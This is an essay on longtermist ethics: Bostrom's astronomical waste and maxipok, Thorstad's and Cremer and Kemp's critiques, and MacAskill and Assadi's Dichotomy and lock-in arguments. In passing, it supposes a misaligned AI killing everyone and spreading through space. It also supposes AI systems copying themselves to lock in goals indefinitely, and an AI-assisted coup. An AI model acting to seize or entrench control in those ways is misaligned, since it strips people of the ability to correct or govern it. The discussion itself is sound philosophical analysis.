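Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every year of delay in developing advanced technology and settling space causes an extremely large loss, because people who could have lived good lives never exist. But it concludes that utilitarians should try to make technological development safe rather than fast. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that later writers often use the phrase for a different loss, the one that occurs if humanity never expands into space or does so badly.

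On this view, safety matters more than speed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a mature civilisation would last until a fixed date a billion years from now and produce the same amount of value each year. Waiting a century would lose one ten-millionth of the total. If the wait reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, the expected gain would be roughly 100,000 times the loss.

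Bostrom's scheme gives people a reason to reach technological maturity eventually but very little reason to hurry. In his 2013 paper he calls a delay of even several million years "brief". A civilisation that starts from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have, so a slow start makes little difference. He also doubts that the shortest path to maturity is the best one. If people keep making discoveries before they have the wisdom and coordination to handle them, they may find a technology that lets almost anyone destroy civilisation.

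Waiting has two other drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. First, humanity might die of something else in the meantime. If the risk from other causes is 0.1% per century, a century's delay has to reduce the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Second, the people alive today will die. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considered the view that a desirable future must include as many of them as possible. On that view, even a smooth transition eighty years from now could count as a major existential catastrophe, because almost everyone now living would miss it. He left the question open and returned to the timing of superintelligence in a 2026 model.

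### Thorstad's corrections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that common calculations overstate the value of preventing existential catastrophe by many orders of magnitude, even granting that more good lives make a better world. He models only extinction, so his criticism affects the argument about stagnation indirectly, through the estimates of future population.

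The first mistake he identifies concerns the period that a risk covers. Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This claim, which assumes 10^16 future lives on Earth, holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century could be no more than about two in a million. Several well-known estimates for the present century are between 15% and 20%. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require an enormous drop in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

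Thorstad also objects that the estimates ignore other dangers. The 10^16 lives on Earth would exist only if humanity survives for the full billion years. With a constant extinction risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect to complete about 99 more centuries, and with a risk of 20%, only about four. His recalculations, some of which use estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, give far fewer expected lives.

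| Scenario | Original estimate | Risk of 0.1% per century | Risk of 1% per century | Risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, a billion lives per century | 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 4 × 10^9 |
| Earth, ten billion lives per century | 10^14 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^28 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 |

The second row starts lower than the first because it assumes that people will live on Earth for only a million years.

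Thorstad's remaining objection is that the number of people a place could support does not reliably predict how many will live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than five in 1965. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without any threat to humanity's survival. Technology might reverse the decline by making it easier to raise children, but washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours have not reversed it so far.

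Slower expansion into space also reduces the expected value of preventing extinction. Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then supposes that each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends settlers to the next star, five light years away. With that change, prevention does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century.

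By the table's figures, this does little to help a society that decides not to pursue maturity. Each column has at least 10^15 times as many lives in the Milky Way as on Earth, so staying on Earth still loses nearly all of them. But these figures are generous because they spread each population evenly over time, although settlers would need many thousands of years to fill the Milky Way. With a risk of 1% per century, humanity has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the galaxy. Risk would have to fall a great deal for the larger populations to exist.

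Bostrom gives reasons to expect existential risk to fall at technological maturity. A mature civilisation would have colonies that no disaster on a single planet could destroy, fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. Thorstad doubts the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the hypothesis is false, reaching maturity adds much less value to the future, so failing to reach it is a much smaller loss.

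Falling birth rates cast doubt on the premise that a mature civilisation would create vast numbers of people. If people on other planets also want small families, much of the galaxy may stay empty. Software minds could be an exception, because their designers could make them want to multiply. The case against stagnation therefore depends heavily on whether software minds are possible and whether their lives can be good. Falling birth rates could also cause an unplanned plateau, since a shrinking population may end economic growth.

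### Three hard cases

Ten billion people could have good health, fair courts and no poverty, decide after a long debate that they have enough technology, and live this way for a billion years. This outcome would count as permanent stagnation, as would a world of starving survivors who never rediscover farming.

Imagine that these people also keep a superintelligence in a sealed vault that they never open, and that it could invent everything else within a month. By Bostrom's standard their society is then technologically mature, so it isn't stagnant. Anyone who calls it a flawed realization has to judge that it wastes most of the possible value. Someone who judges outcomes by adding up lives will agree that it does, but someone who cares about justice or average well-being may not. Daily life is the same with or without the vault. The vault gives people a way out if an asteroid approaches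 or they change their minds, which is a good reason to prefer having it but not a reason to think that people without it live in a catastrophe.

A century-long pause isn't stagnation, because humanity still reaches technological maturity, and by Bostrom's reckoning the delay is very short. The danger is that the means of enforcing the pause might last longer than anyone intended. A treaty that expires unless governments renew it is unlikely to last forever, but a world police force with the power to watch every laboratory might look for reasons to continue existing after the pause was meant to end.

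Suppose a law bans superintelligence, and no parliament ever repeals it, although any future parliament could. Humanity "never reaches" technological maturity, so the definition of permanent stagnation applies. But Bostrom's general definition of existential risk refers to the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's *potential*, and humanity keeps that potential as long as it can still repeal the law. The definition of flawed realization explicitly requires that the flaw be irreparable, but the definition of permanent stagnation has no such condition.

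Such a law would also be unlikely to last for very long periods. If the chance of repeal is one in a thousand each century, the chance that the law is repealed within half a million years is more than 99%. Even that delay is short by Bostrom's reckoning. The chances might not be independent, since people could come to treat an old ban as sacred. Extinction could also come first. If people face a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance that they repeal the law before they die out is only about one in eleven. A revisable ban is therefore dangerous mainly if life under it is unsafe, and people might be able to make life safer without lifting the ban.

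### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote the best-known critique of this way of thinking while working at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call it the techno-utopian approach and say that it combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond present humanity.
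- Total utilitarianism: the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.
- Strong longtermism: in some situations we should choose whatever has the best effects on the very long run.

They describe the approach as an ideal type, so a given author may hold only some of these beliefs.

Their most basic objection is that Bostrom has built a contested ideal into the definition of catastrophe. Under his definition, a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, and so is extinction in a nuclear war next year. They suspect most people would find it strange to treat these as equally bad. As evidence that only a minority shares the ideal, they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.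 They accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry about letting a small group decide for everyone what humanity should become.

Two outcomes can belong to the same class without being equally bad. Even a strict total utilitarian would much prefer a billion good years on Earth to extinction. But Bostrom describes stagnation and extinction as "of comparable seriousness", and with his largest estimates the difference between them nearly disappears. Anyone whose only aim is to avoid existential catastrophe, as his rule of thumb maxipok recommends, would have no reason to prefer the peaceful society to extinction.

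Cremer and Kemp also object that the approach neglects disasters after which humanity could still reach technological maturity. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that from the perspective of humanity as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes will change the long-run future. Economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead. Damage can also spread, as when a moderate volcanic eruption hits vital infrastructure. Demographic work by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, which Thorstad cites, further supports the objection. It suggests that wars and famines in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. This matters most if the future population will be small,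 so it also depends on humanity not expanding vastly into space.

The objection most relevant to policy is that the approach can license exceptional measures, since preventing even a tiny risk can seem to justify almost anything when an astronomical number of lives is at stake. Cremer and Kemp compare this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He's almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that, by a simple expected-value calculation, you should pay.

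Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers how to survive if some invention would destroy civilisation by default. One measure he describes is a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear, with cameras and microphones to detect anyone making a weapon of mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp argue that people are trapped between developing technologies so dangerous that they need constant surveillance and stopping, which would count as an existential catastrophe anyway because they would fail to reach technological maturity. They note that the paper appeared in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, though some readers take it as pure speculation, and that governments often keep emergency powers long after the emergency.

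This is a trap only if stopping is itself a disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it would be, because natural dangers would eventually destroy a humanity that gave up all further progress. Cremer and Kemp answer that people could protect themselves against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other dangerous technology. They cite Ord's estimate that the natural risk of extinction is at most about 0.05% per century. At that rate, humanity could expect to survive for about 200,000 years with its current defences. Ord is probably right that humanity would not survive many millions of years without new defences, but people could forgo superintelligence and still develop defences against asteroids.

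### Keeping options open

Some of these criticisms overlook Bostrom's own warnings. In the 2013 paper, he writes that people could use talk of speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk. He adds that a global surveillance system might itself lead to permanent stagnation or a flawed realization under a repressive regime. These are good reasons not to build one, but they count against tyranny mainly because it might ruin the long-run future. A tyranny that lasted two centuries and then gave way to a flourishing mature civilisation would not be an existential catastrophe, whatever it did to the people under it.

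Bostrom responds to the charge of imposing an ideal mainly by appealing to moral uncertainty. He argues that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures, so we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise what is good and act on it. For this we want better judgement, better cooperation and greater technological powers, acquired without corrupting our values. He adds that one needn't be a utilitarian to care about this. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, regards the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves our loyalty.

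This is a strong argument against extinction and against any regime that nobody could ever remove, but a weak one against the peaceful society with a revisable ban, whose descendants can still choose differently. It also counts against some routes to maturity, because a superintelligence that nobody could correct might close off far more options than a law against building one.

Cremer and Kemp raise a further difficulty with Ord's similar proposal that humanity first reduce existential risk and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its potential. They argue that people have to make some decisions about which futures are worth protecting before they can know what threatens those futures. A transhumanist will see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else will see faster progress as one. Cremer and Kemp agree that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction or a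 nuclear winter. They recommend studying the risk of human extinction separately from the question of which kinds of society are good, and they kept this recommendation in a revised version of the paper published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024).

A smaller change to Bostrom's scheme would remove the hardest cases. Permanent stagnation could be defined as humanity losing the ability to reach technological maturity, rather than never reaching it. An unrecovered collapse or a plateau under a government that nobody could overthrow would still qualify, but a society that freely declined to build superintelligence and could change its mind would not. Forgoing superintelligence would then no longer be a catastrophe in itself, and a defender of the build-or-forgo claim would have to show that the choice is likely to become irreversible or to leave people in danger.

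### Trajectories without a built-in goal

Another way to avoid building an ideal into the categories is to describe what happens and leave the evaluation until later. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), distinguish four broad paths:

- Status quo: civilisation continues into the distant future in a form broadly like the present one.
- Catastrophe: one or more events cause civilisation significant harm.
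- Technological transformation: a radical breakthrough puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course.
- Astronomical: civilisation expands beyond Earth into the wider cosmos.

A future can follow more than one trajectory at once. A misaligned superintelligence would be a technological transformation and a catastrophe, and it might also expand into space. The peaceful society that declines to go further would be on a status quo trajectory, which is not by definition a success or a failure.

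Baum and colleagues then show how much the ranking depends on ethics. Someone who cares about total well-being may prefer astronomical expansion, but someone who cares about the average has less reason to want a large population. Someone most concerned about suffering might even consider growth bad if it meant that many more beings suffered. Some people would also count animals, 68 billion of which were slaughtered for food in 2012. If their suffering outweighs the good in human lives, continuing as we are could be worse than it looks, although cheap meat grown without animals might change that.

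Baum and colleagues do partly agree with Bostrom on the facts. They think a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last into the distant future, if only because the Sun and the rest of the cosmos will change. A few centuries of modest economic growth or environmental damage could also produce a very different civilisation. Besides refusing new inventions, a society that wanted to stay roughly the same for a billion years would therefore need to keep its population from dwindling, defend itself against natural disasters, and eventually either protect Earth from a hotter Sun or leave.

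## Is the value of the future all or nothing?

Even if nobody builds a misaligned AI and humanity survives, the future could be worth anything from a small fraction of the best possible future to nearly as much. Those differences hardly matter if almost every likely future is either close to worthless or close to the best. Someone who believes this can concentrate on avoiding the worthless futures. Philosophers have mostly debated this belief in connection with Bostrom's rule of thumb.

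### Bostrom's rule and his reason for it

Maxipok is the rule that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A magnificent civilisation and a tolerable one both count as OK. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom similarly equated the safety of technological development with the probability that people eventually colonise space, which leaves out how good life in the colonies would be.

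In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepts that the very long run matters most but denies that this makes existential risk the top priority. People might also do a lot of good through smaller "trajectory changes", which alter how the future unfolds without preventing or causing a catastrophe. For example, the framers could easily have written a different US Constitution, but the one they wrote is now hard to change. Preventing extinction would be better than making the future one millionth better through improved social norms, but a project certain to achieve that improvement does more good than one with a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction.

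Beckstead e-mailed his arguments to Bostrom before publishing them and printed the reply at the end of the post. Bostrom's statement about when the concept of existential risk is most useful originally comes from that reply. He wrote that the concept is more useful if the futures people should expect "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If many different scenarios are about equally plausible and their quality varies continuously, the concept is less useful and people need a more complicated calculation.

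Bostrom gave two reasons to expect outcomes to fall into sharp categories: extinction is nearly all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. He called the second reason only "a thought". He also conceded that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary more or less continuously and have a similarly continuous effect on the long-term outcome. His main defence of a simple rule was practical. He argued that weakening a principle makes it safer from objections but eventually reduces it to something like "do what is best", which is true but useless.

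### Two ways to improve the future

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi work out the more complicated calculation. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.) They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. Px and Pb are the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe in each case. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future if people do avoid it. Counting a catastrophe as worth 0, the action's total impact is:

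(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

They apply this to a choice about world government. In their example, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and there is a 1% risk that one of them does so within the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times.

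| | Chance of avoiding extinction (P) | Value if people avoid it (K) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of forming the world government is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, so forming the world government is the worse choice. Someone following maxipok would still support it, because it makes an OK outcome more likely.

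The example depends heavily on its numbers. A world government would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5%. It would also be better if the 1% risk returned every century and nothing else could stop it, because the chance of surviving six such centuries is only about 94%. The example also assumes that the 5% loss lasts practically forever. If people overthrew the world government after a thousand years, the loss would be trivial next to a future of a billion years.

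### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok would be justified if a claim they call Dichotomy were true. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other near some very high value, and no action can move the future into the gap between them. Maxipok then follows if people can change the chance of catastrophe and if differences in value within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap, two assumptions they don't dispute.

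Because Dichotomy isn't a claim about AI, someone could accept it and still think that a superintelligence serving a dictator would lead to a future in the worthless cluster. But if Dichotomy is false, sorting futures into good and bad leaves out much of what makes one future better than another.

Dichotomy looks false at first sight. If one person ruled the world permanently, the value of the future would depend on what that person wanted and could fall anywhere from the best possible to the worst. MacAskill and Assadi therefore look for reasons why middling futures might be rare.

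### Would good societies become the best ones?

The value of the future might be all or nothing because, as Bostrom suggests, good civilisations approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a passing object that is either captured by a planet's gravity or escapes it. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90% of it, as people worked out what was right and acted on it.

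A dictator is again the clearest counterexample. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind. Societies without a dictator could fail in the same ways, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on what they had learned. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that cultural evolution will force every society into one form, because future people should understand its pressures well enough to resist them together. If every society did end up in one form, Dichotomy would hold, but that form might be mediocre.

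A subtler argument for convergence is that people's appetite for personal luxuries fades as they get richer, but their wish to do good may not. Suppose Maria already spends *x* units of money on herself. Another unit spent on herself gives her 1/*x* units of satisfaction, while a unit spent on doing good always gives her 0.001. If she has a million units of money, she will spend 1,000 on herself and the other 99.9% on good causes, although she cares about them only slightly. In a very rich future, most resources might likewise go to moral ends.

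But some selfish wishes don't fade. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. One person's wish to be richer than everyone else is easy to satisfy, but if a million people share it, they can compete without limit. And people who do spend their fortunes on moral ends may be wrong about morality. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them, for example, building endless temples to a favoured god.

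One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defends a limited form of convergence, arguing that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share what they know. If one person simply wants to help chickens and another simply wants to help cows, no new information would settle their dispute. How much convergence to expect therefore depends on how many people want to do whatever is right. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in a related Forethought series, argues against expecting widespread convergence, even if no major obstacle would stop motivated people from creating a great future.

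### Is there a ceiling on value?

Middling futures would also be rare if it were easy to get close to the best one. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, little suffering and a flourishing natural world. They find it intuitive that no future is good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that even the best future imaginable isn't enormously better than common-sense utopia.

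A theory can capture this intuition by putting an upper limit on value. Let *s* be the total well-being in a future, measured in some large unit, and let the value of that future be tanh(*s*), a function that rises steeply at first and flattens out just below 1. A future with *s* = 3 then has a value of 0.995, and one with *s* = 300 is hardly better. Under this theory, extinction is a disaster, but most futures in which people survive and live well are almost as good as possible. The limit also avoids puzzles like Pascal's Mugging, because no reward can be large enough to justify paying for a promise that is sufficiently unlikely to come true.

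This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling on value is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, many futures will fall well short of it. If it is too low, the world may already be near it, leaving little to gain from a long future.

The ceiling also makes the right choice on Earth depend on how well things have gone elsewhere. If aliens have already filled the universe with good lives, humans can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so twice as many good human lives would add about twice as much value. The ceiling would then barely affect how people should compare human futures.

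The most serious problem is that how bad things can get doesn't seem to have a matching limit. Suppose all the resources of the solar system go into keeping a vast number of beings in agony, and someone offers you a gamble that would either end this painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, you should accept only if the chance of ending it is more than 90%. Most people would at least take the risk of increasing the agony very seriously, whereas making a utopia ten times larger seems much less important.

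If value has a low ceiling but no floor, some bad futures could be enormously worse than others, and humanity's survival might even be bad in expectation. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so using all of them to create suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of this would outweigh everything good that people could hope for. Someone who accepted these premises would have reason to favor extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok implies.

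The commenter who defended convergence doubts that the future will contain vast numbers of such lives, because beings who would rather die could usually end their lives. He worries about one exception, that someone might deliberately create suffering to threaten others. But his reply is only partly reassuring, because beings in someone else's power may be unable to end their lives, as farmed animals are today.

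### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy might still be true if the best ways of using matter and energy are vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call this possibility Extremity of the Best, and they call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be a computer that creates the most pleasure per joule. If Extremity of the Best is true, a civilisation that produced valorium would have an enormously good future, while one that produced anything else would achieve only a tiny fraction of that value. They count the claim as true if the best uses yield, on average, more than a thousand times as much value as other uses that do some good.

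Yudkowsky's claim that almost all value disappears if an AI's goals omit something like boredom also implies that the best futures are vastly better than those that narrowly miss. Whether they are depends on how good the likely uses of resources are. The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't settle this, because people don't arrange matter at random. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no possible arrangements are working cars either, but General Motors still produces cars.

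People's accounts of their own lives give some evidence for extreme peaks. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up all the rest of life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that the bliss he felt for a few seconds during epileptic episodes was worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

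Research on perception suggests smaller differences. The perceived strength of light, sound or weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount. Pleasure may work similarly. But this could be true within one kind of experience and not across kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if both are far better than eating ice cream.

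People's choices between lives also count against the idea that the best possible experiences are vastly better than the best human ones. Suppose you could have ten years as good as your best moments, or three days of the best experience possible for any being followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so somebody who chooses the ten good years presumably doesn't think the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better. But people may be unable to imagine that experience. Natural selection didn't favor making humans as happy as they could be. It did favor a capacity for extreme pain, because an animal can die in minutes but can't gain a comparable advantage in that time. A designed mind might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain.

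MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about Extremity of the Best, which is reasonable given how thin this evidence is. The evidence also covers only pleasure and pain. If beauty or friendship is valuable in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the best possible friendship is a thousand times better than an ordinary one.

### Dividing the future

Even if the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good, people might devote only part of the universe to them. Suppose five groups each control a fifth of the reachable stars. Two groups produce 1,000 units of value per star, and the other three produce 1. The future then has about 40% of the best possible value. If one more group adopted the better use, it would have about 60%. Individuals could likewise divide their budgets among selfish, misguided and valuable projects.

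Giving better moral views a little more influence before people settle space could therefore make the future a little better, even without preventing a catastrophe. Dividing resources among groups could also produce middling outcomes if value has a ceiling. Some groups might create good lives while others created suffering, and the total value would depend on how many resources each group controlled.

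The forum commenter objects that resources might end up divided among a vast number of groups, whose differences would average out. If a thousand equal groups each had a 40% chance of choosing the best use, and chose independently, the share devoted to it would be between 37% and 43% about 95% of the time. Most futures would then be almost equally valuable, so avoiding extinction before the division might matter most. But the groups would all descend from one civilisation, and a religion or education system that shaped all of them could change the average. If it raised each group's chance from 40% to 44%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth.

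### What uncertainty does to Dichotomy

Few people can be sure whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how extreme the best outcomes are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you are 50% confident that the future will be worth either 0 or 1, and otherwise think every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. You should then think there is a 40% chance that it will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

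If improving political institutions would make the future 2% better if Dichotomy is false and achieve nothing if it is true, then someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance should still expect a 1% improvement. In a very large future, that could be worth more than many efforts to prevent extinction.

This calculation assumes that as much is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be much better in a world where it is true, perhaps people should act mostly as if it is. That depends on how to compare value between moral theories, which philosophers disagree about. One method is to treat some familiar event, such as stubbing a toe, as equally important under every theory. On that scale, the best future is much better if Extremity of the Best is true, so that theory gets more weight than its probability alone would give it.

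MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same method would give even more weight to wilder theories. Suppose you are 90% confident that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as a typical one, 9% confident that it is 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% confident that it is 100,000 times as good. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected multiple. If your confidence keeps falling tenfold while the multiple grows a hundredfold, the total grows without limit, and each wilder theory counts for more than the last. Anyone who doesn't follow this reasoning all the way needs a reason to stop at the theory that supports Dichotomy.

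### Lock-in

Maxipok could also be right for a reason unrelated to Dichotomy. If every change short of extinction eventually fades, people can affect the long-run future only by preventing extinction. Wars and dictatorships that seem momentous today may make no difference in a million years.

This view would justify maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. It would not justify maxipok as Bostrom states it, because existential catastrophes include many outcomes in which civilisation survives. For example, if a misaligned AI killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy, a civilisation descended from humanity would have survived. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that someone whose goal was to maximise the chance of such survival would have no reason to work on aligning AI.

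They expect some changes to last because of lock-in, in which civilisation enters, or starts to slide into, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider lock-in reasonably likely this century, and at least as likely as extinction. For example, AGI could enforce a constitution or a set of laws indefinitely. Human institutions change partly because each generation has to persuade the next, but an AI system could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and check its current goals against the originals.

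Space settlement could have a similar effect if a group that holds a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to cross light years and hit precise targets, while the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled each system first might then keep it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that new inventions have often upset the balance of power, and that this would stop once people had invented all the major technologies. Powerful groups with advanced AI would also predict events better and be less likely to lose influence through a mistake.

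Lock-in can happen in stages. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find ways to hold it for another twenty, and acquire AGI before those twenty years end. An AI-assisted coup could therefore have permanent effects even if the plotters had no plan beyond the next decade.

AI systems may not be able to preserve a set of values forever. The same forum commenter points out that an AI that keeps learning may start to understand its concepts differently. A system told to protect "democracy" could obey faithfully for a million years and end up protecting something its designers wouldn't recognise as democracy. Comparing the system with an old copy would reveal the change, but the old copy might not be able to apply its values to an unfamiliar world.

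Some changes could also last even if people were free to reverse them. A ruling group might keep its values for as long as it existed because it liked them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* therefore uses a broader idea than lock-in. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how valuable the distant future is. The world government in the earlier example would meet this standard only if its citizens never managed, or never wanted, to undo the loss of diversity.

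### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Some of the best criticism of MacAskill and Assadi comes from people who agree with much of what they say. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be true or false. He thinks people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. Bostrom himself called it at best a rule of thumb, so one wrong answer doesn't refute it.

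MacAskill and Assadi say they are replacing the maxipok rule with a more precise claim. The claim is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks that even people who broadly accept maxipok might not accept this. In his view, MacAskill and Assadi refute a very strong claim and then recommend their own priorities without showing that pursuing those would do more good. Those priorities include postponing irreversible decisions and spreading power over AI more widely.

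Another reader notes a practical advantage of maxipok, which is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. This is a good reason for governments to negotiate about extinction first. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, complains that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they can't agree whether to slow AI development or to hurry to align AI before somebody less careful builds it. That is a real difficulty, but people know even less about how to improve the values of a distant civilisation.

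Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He allows exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

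If he is right, maxipok is a better guide than the world-government example suggests. Suppose permanent authoritarian control would destroy 95% of the future's value instead of 5%. Forming the world government would then be an existential catastrophe, and someone following maxipok would reject it, as would someone doing the full calculation.

But this version of Dichotomy doesn't justify dividing outcomes by whether AI is aligned. A superintelligence might faithfully enforce a constitution that ignores the suffering of conscious software. It would be aligned with the people who wrote it, but the resulting civilisation could lose more than 90% of the possible value. The important distinction would then be between good and bad lock-ins, and aligned AI could produce either. Improving values and institutions would count as preventing catastrophes, so anyone who accepted the weaker Dichotomy would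 have reason to do much of what MacAskill and Assadi recommend.

It also leaves large differences among the bad futures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that civilisation ends up with an average of 1% of the possible value, and a 10% chance that it gets all of it. Raising the average of the bad futures from 1% to 9% would do as much good as raising the chance of the best future by about seven percentage points, but someone who ignored everything below the 10% line would miss this.

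Cotton-Barratt says he finds his proposal intuitively appealing, and it seems to require Extremity of the Best or something close to it. Another forum commenter instead divides futures by whether humanity goes through some comprehensive process of reflection before deciding what to do with the universe. He expects futures without such a process to have close to no value, because people would probably get at least one crucial question wrong. But he adds that the value of futures with one would depend on what share of resources people used as the process recommended, and that this share could be anything.

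### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill had already challenged the exclusive focus on catastrophe in his essay series *Better Futures*. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, that would make the future roughly worthless. Flourishing means making the future better if people survive. These correspond to P and K in the formula, so the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future would be if people survive.

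He illustrates the difference by supposing that the chance of survival is above 80%, but that a future in which people survive achieves less than 10% of the best feasible value. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72, which is 36 times as much.

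These numbers measure how much there is to gain, not how hard it would be to achieve. People may have a fairly clear idea of how to make a pandemic less likely and almost none of how to make a galactic civilisation morally better. The comparison also assumes that great futures are hard to reach. If surviving societies would achieve 90% of the best feasible value, eliminating catastrophe would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the case for flourishing therefore depends on whether near-best futures are a big or a small target.

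MacAskill's scheme keeps part of the binary framing. He groups a misaligned takeover with extinction among the roughly worthless futures, which leaves little room for an AI successor whose civilisation was valuable in its own right. He departs from the framing because he thinks the future could still fall far short of the best even if people avoid such a takeover.

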